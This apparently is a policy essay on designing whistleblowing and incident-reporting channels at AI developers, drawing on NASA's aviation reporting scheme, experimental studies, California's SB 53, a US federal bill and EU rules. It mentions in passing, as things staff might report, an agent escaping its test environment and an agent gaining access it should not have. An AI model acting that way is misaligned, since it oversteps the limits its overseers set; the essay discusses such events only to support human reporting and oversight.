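A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate, involved no crime or accident, and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation if it learns of it another way. The government gives up very little by offering this limited immunity, which is very valuable to a pilot who has, for example, flown at the wrong altitude.

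The system now receives about 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million. In the late 1990s it handled about 30,000 a year on a budget of about $2 million. That is roughly $67 per report, less than a quarter of the triage cost assumed earlier for a bounty.

Pilots choose what to report, so the reports cannot show how common a problem is. Pilots have the strongest reason to report mistakes that the FAA might detect anyway, since that is when immunity helps them. NASA can warn the industry about a hazard but cannot make anyone fix it. The scheme was designed for people admitting their own errors, and an employee who wants to accuse her superiors needs different protection.

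An AI developer could copy part of NASA's aviation reporting system by promising not to discipline staff who quickly report their own mistakes, such as giving an agent too much access during a test. The promise would be weaker than NASA's, because the company would both receive the report and decide on the punishment. Several developers could solve this by paying an outside body to receive reports, remove names and send the lessons to all of them. An agent that escapes its test environment at one company may well do so at another, just as two flight crews misread the same landing approach.

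### Why some reporting channels fail

A reporting channel does not help if employees expect nothing to come of their reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes laboratory experiments that varied how an organisation punished misconduct. When punishment was mild and hesitant, almost nobody reported misconduct, and it was more common with a reporting system than without one. The researchers suggest that the system weakened people's own motivation to follow the rules. When punishment was severe and certain, people were willing to report, and the system could deter misconduct.

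Repairing a flawed model or delaying its release is the equivalent of punishing a wrongdoer. If a developer receives a warning and launches on schedule without explaining why, its staff learn that warnings are pointless.

Stronger protection for whistleblowers brings in more reports but may make each one less informative. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection increased reporting, as expected, but did not improve the detection or deterrence of misconduct as much as theory predicted. Claims without merit explain only part of the shortfall. For instance, an employee who expects to lose her job has a reason to file a complaint if complaining makes her harder to dismiss. More reports don't by themselves catch more misconduct, so the people who receive them need the time and expertise to investigate.

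Employees must also trust the reporting channel. *Protections, not money, can boost internal corporate whistleblowing* (2015), on research co-written by Cynthia Guthrie of Bucknell University, advises managers to focus on protections against retaliation that employees find credible. U4, an anti-corruption resource centre in Norway, recommends that an independent office handle reports. Some channels fail for practical reasons, such as a web link that leads to the wrong page.

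A study of nurses by Granville King, which Tilton describes, shows one reason to make reporting channels independent of direct managers. Nurses were more likely to tell their direct supervisor about a colleague who gave a patient the wrong medicine than about one who did not wash their hands. The seriousness of the problem had no clear effect on whether they told administrators. If employees at AI companies behave the same way, the most serious warnings will go to their direct manager, who may be responsible for launching the model on time.

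Some companies worry that government awards make employees skip internal channels. Iwasaki argues in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* that this worry is unjustified, because the same concern for others leads people to report both internally and externally.

### The position of AI employees

Staff at AI developers have more legal protection than they did in 2024, but that protection depends on where they work, what they do and whether the danger they report involves breaking a law. The table compares the main rules.

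| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | AI Office channel open since November 2025, legal protection from 2 August 2026 |
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees in general | Employees, contractors and others with a working relationship |
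| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law itself | Breaches of law and substantial, specific dangers that break no law | Breaches of the EU's AI Act |
| Internal channel | Large developers must offer an anonymous one | Not required | Required of employers with at least 50 workers |
| Cash award | None | None | None |

SB 53's rules for internal channels address some of the problems above. The developer must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also tell its officers and directors about reports at least once a quarter, except any who are accused. An employee who sues for retaliation has to show only that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

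The law covers a narrow group, though. "Catastrophic risk" means an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer in another department who learns that the company falsified a safety test isn't covered and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. From 2027 the state's attorney general will publish anonymised information about the reports it receives, which should give the first official indication of how often staff use the law.

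The federal bill would let employees complain to the Department of Labor and sue if the department took too long. An employee who won would get her job back and double her lost pay. A company could not use an employment contract to make staff give up these rights. Like the chip bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Employees can report anonymously, in any official EU language, to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models. They are protected only if they report a breach of the law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Ignoring a danger could therefore be a breach in the EU, while in most of the United States it would break no law.

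These gaps matter because safety warnings often threaten profits. *A Public Calling for Private Employees*, a law review article, notes that American protections are strongest when a report helps shareholders, for instance by exposing embezzlement. Employees who object to a harmful but profitable practice take a greater risk, and this includes those whose warnings would delay a popular model.

Secrecy agreements add to the risk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it had never taken shares back and released former staff from the agreements. It published its policy on raising concerns later that year. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing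 policy. Anthropic committed in its safety framework to let staff report breaches of that framework anonymously.

Published policies describe the reporting procedure but not how well it works. Developers do not seem to publish how many concerns their staff raise, how long they take to answer or how often a report changes a decision. None of the leading developers appears to offer staff a fixed payment for each safety report, so there is no direct evidence on how AI employees would respond to one.

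### Bonus, recognition, channel or duty

A bonus per report is the weakest option for safety staff. It could be worth trying for other employees if it covers only reports about products, not people, and has a modest annual limit per person so that nobody makes a living from it.

Recognising good reports afterwards avoids most of the counting problem, because nobody knows in advance what will earn an award. A developer could set aside a yearly sum for the most useful reports. Colleagues who see an engineer promoted after she delayed a launch will learn more about the company than from its policy. But someone has to choose which reports to recognise, and a manager is unlikely to honour one that embarrassed him. People outside the reporter's chain of command should therefore choose, and the reporter should be able to refuse publicity.

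A protected channel addresses the main deterrent to reporting, and it works for problems that nobody thought to list in advance. It costs more than a policy document because an investigator must be able to look at the evidence, answer the reporter and bring the matter to the board. If a developer spent $600,000 a year on two investigators and an outside hotline, that would be less than Anthropic would pay for 20 universal jailbreaks under its bounty. The channel would also cover problems that no outsider could see.

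A duty to report suits events that are easy to recognise, such as a failed safety test, an agent that gained access it should not have, or a request to change a result. It also gives an employee a simple answer when colleagues ask why she spoke up. Tilton suggests that a duty would encourage more women to report. SB 53 already requires developers to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, which they can do only if their staff tell them first.

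If the duty to report is vague or the penalty for silence is harsh, people will report everything to protect themselves. If each of a company's 1,000 employees filed one defensive report every three months, the company would receive 4,000 a year, and reviewing them at $300 each would cost $1.2 million. The penalty also gives someone who has already kept quiet a reason to stay quiet, unless late reports are treated with some leniency.

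An employer can check whether these measures work more easily than a bounty sponsor can, because it knows who might have reported a problem. It can have an outsider survey all staff anonymously, asking whether they noticed a serious safety problem in the past year and whether they told anyone. If 40 people say they noticed one and only 25 say they told anyone, the employer can use the same survey to ask the other 15 why they kept quiet. If most of them say they feared for their careers, a bonus is unlikely to help.
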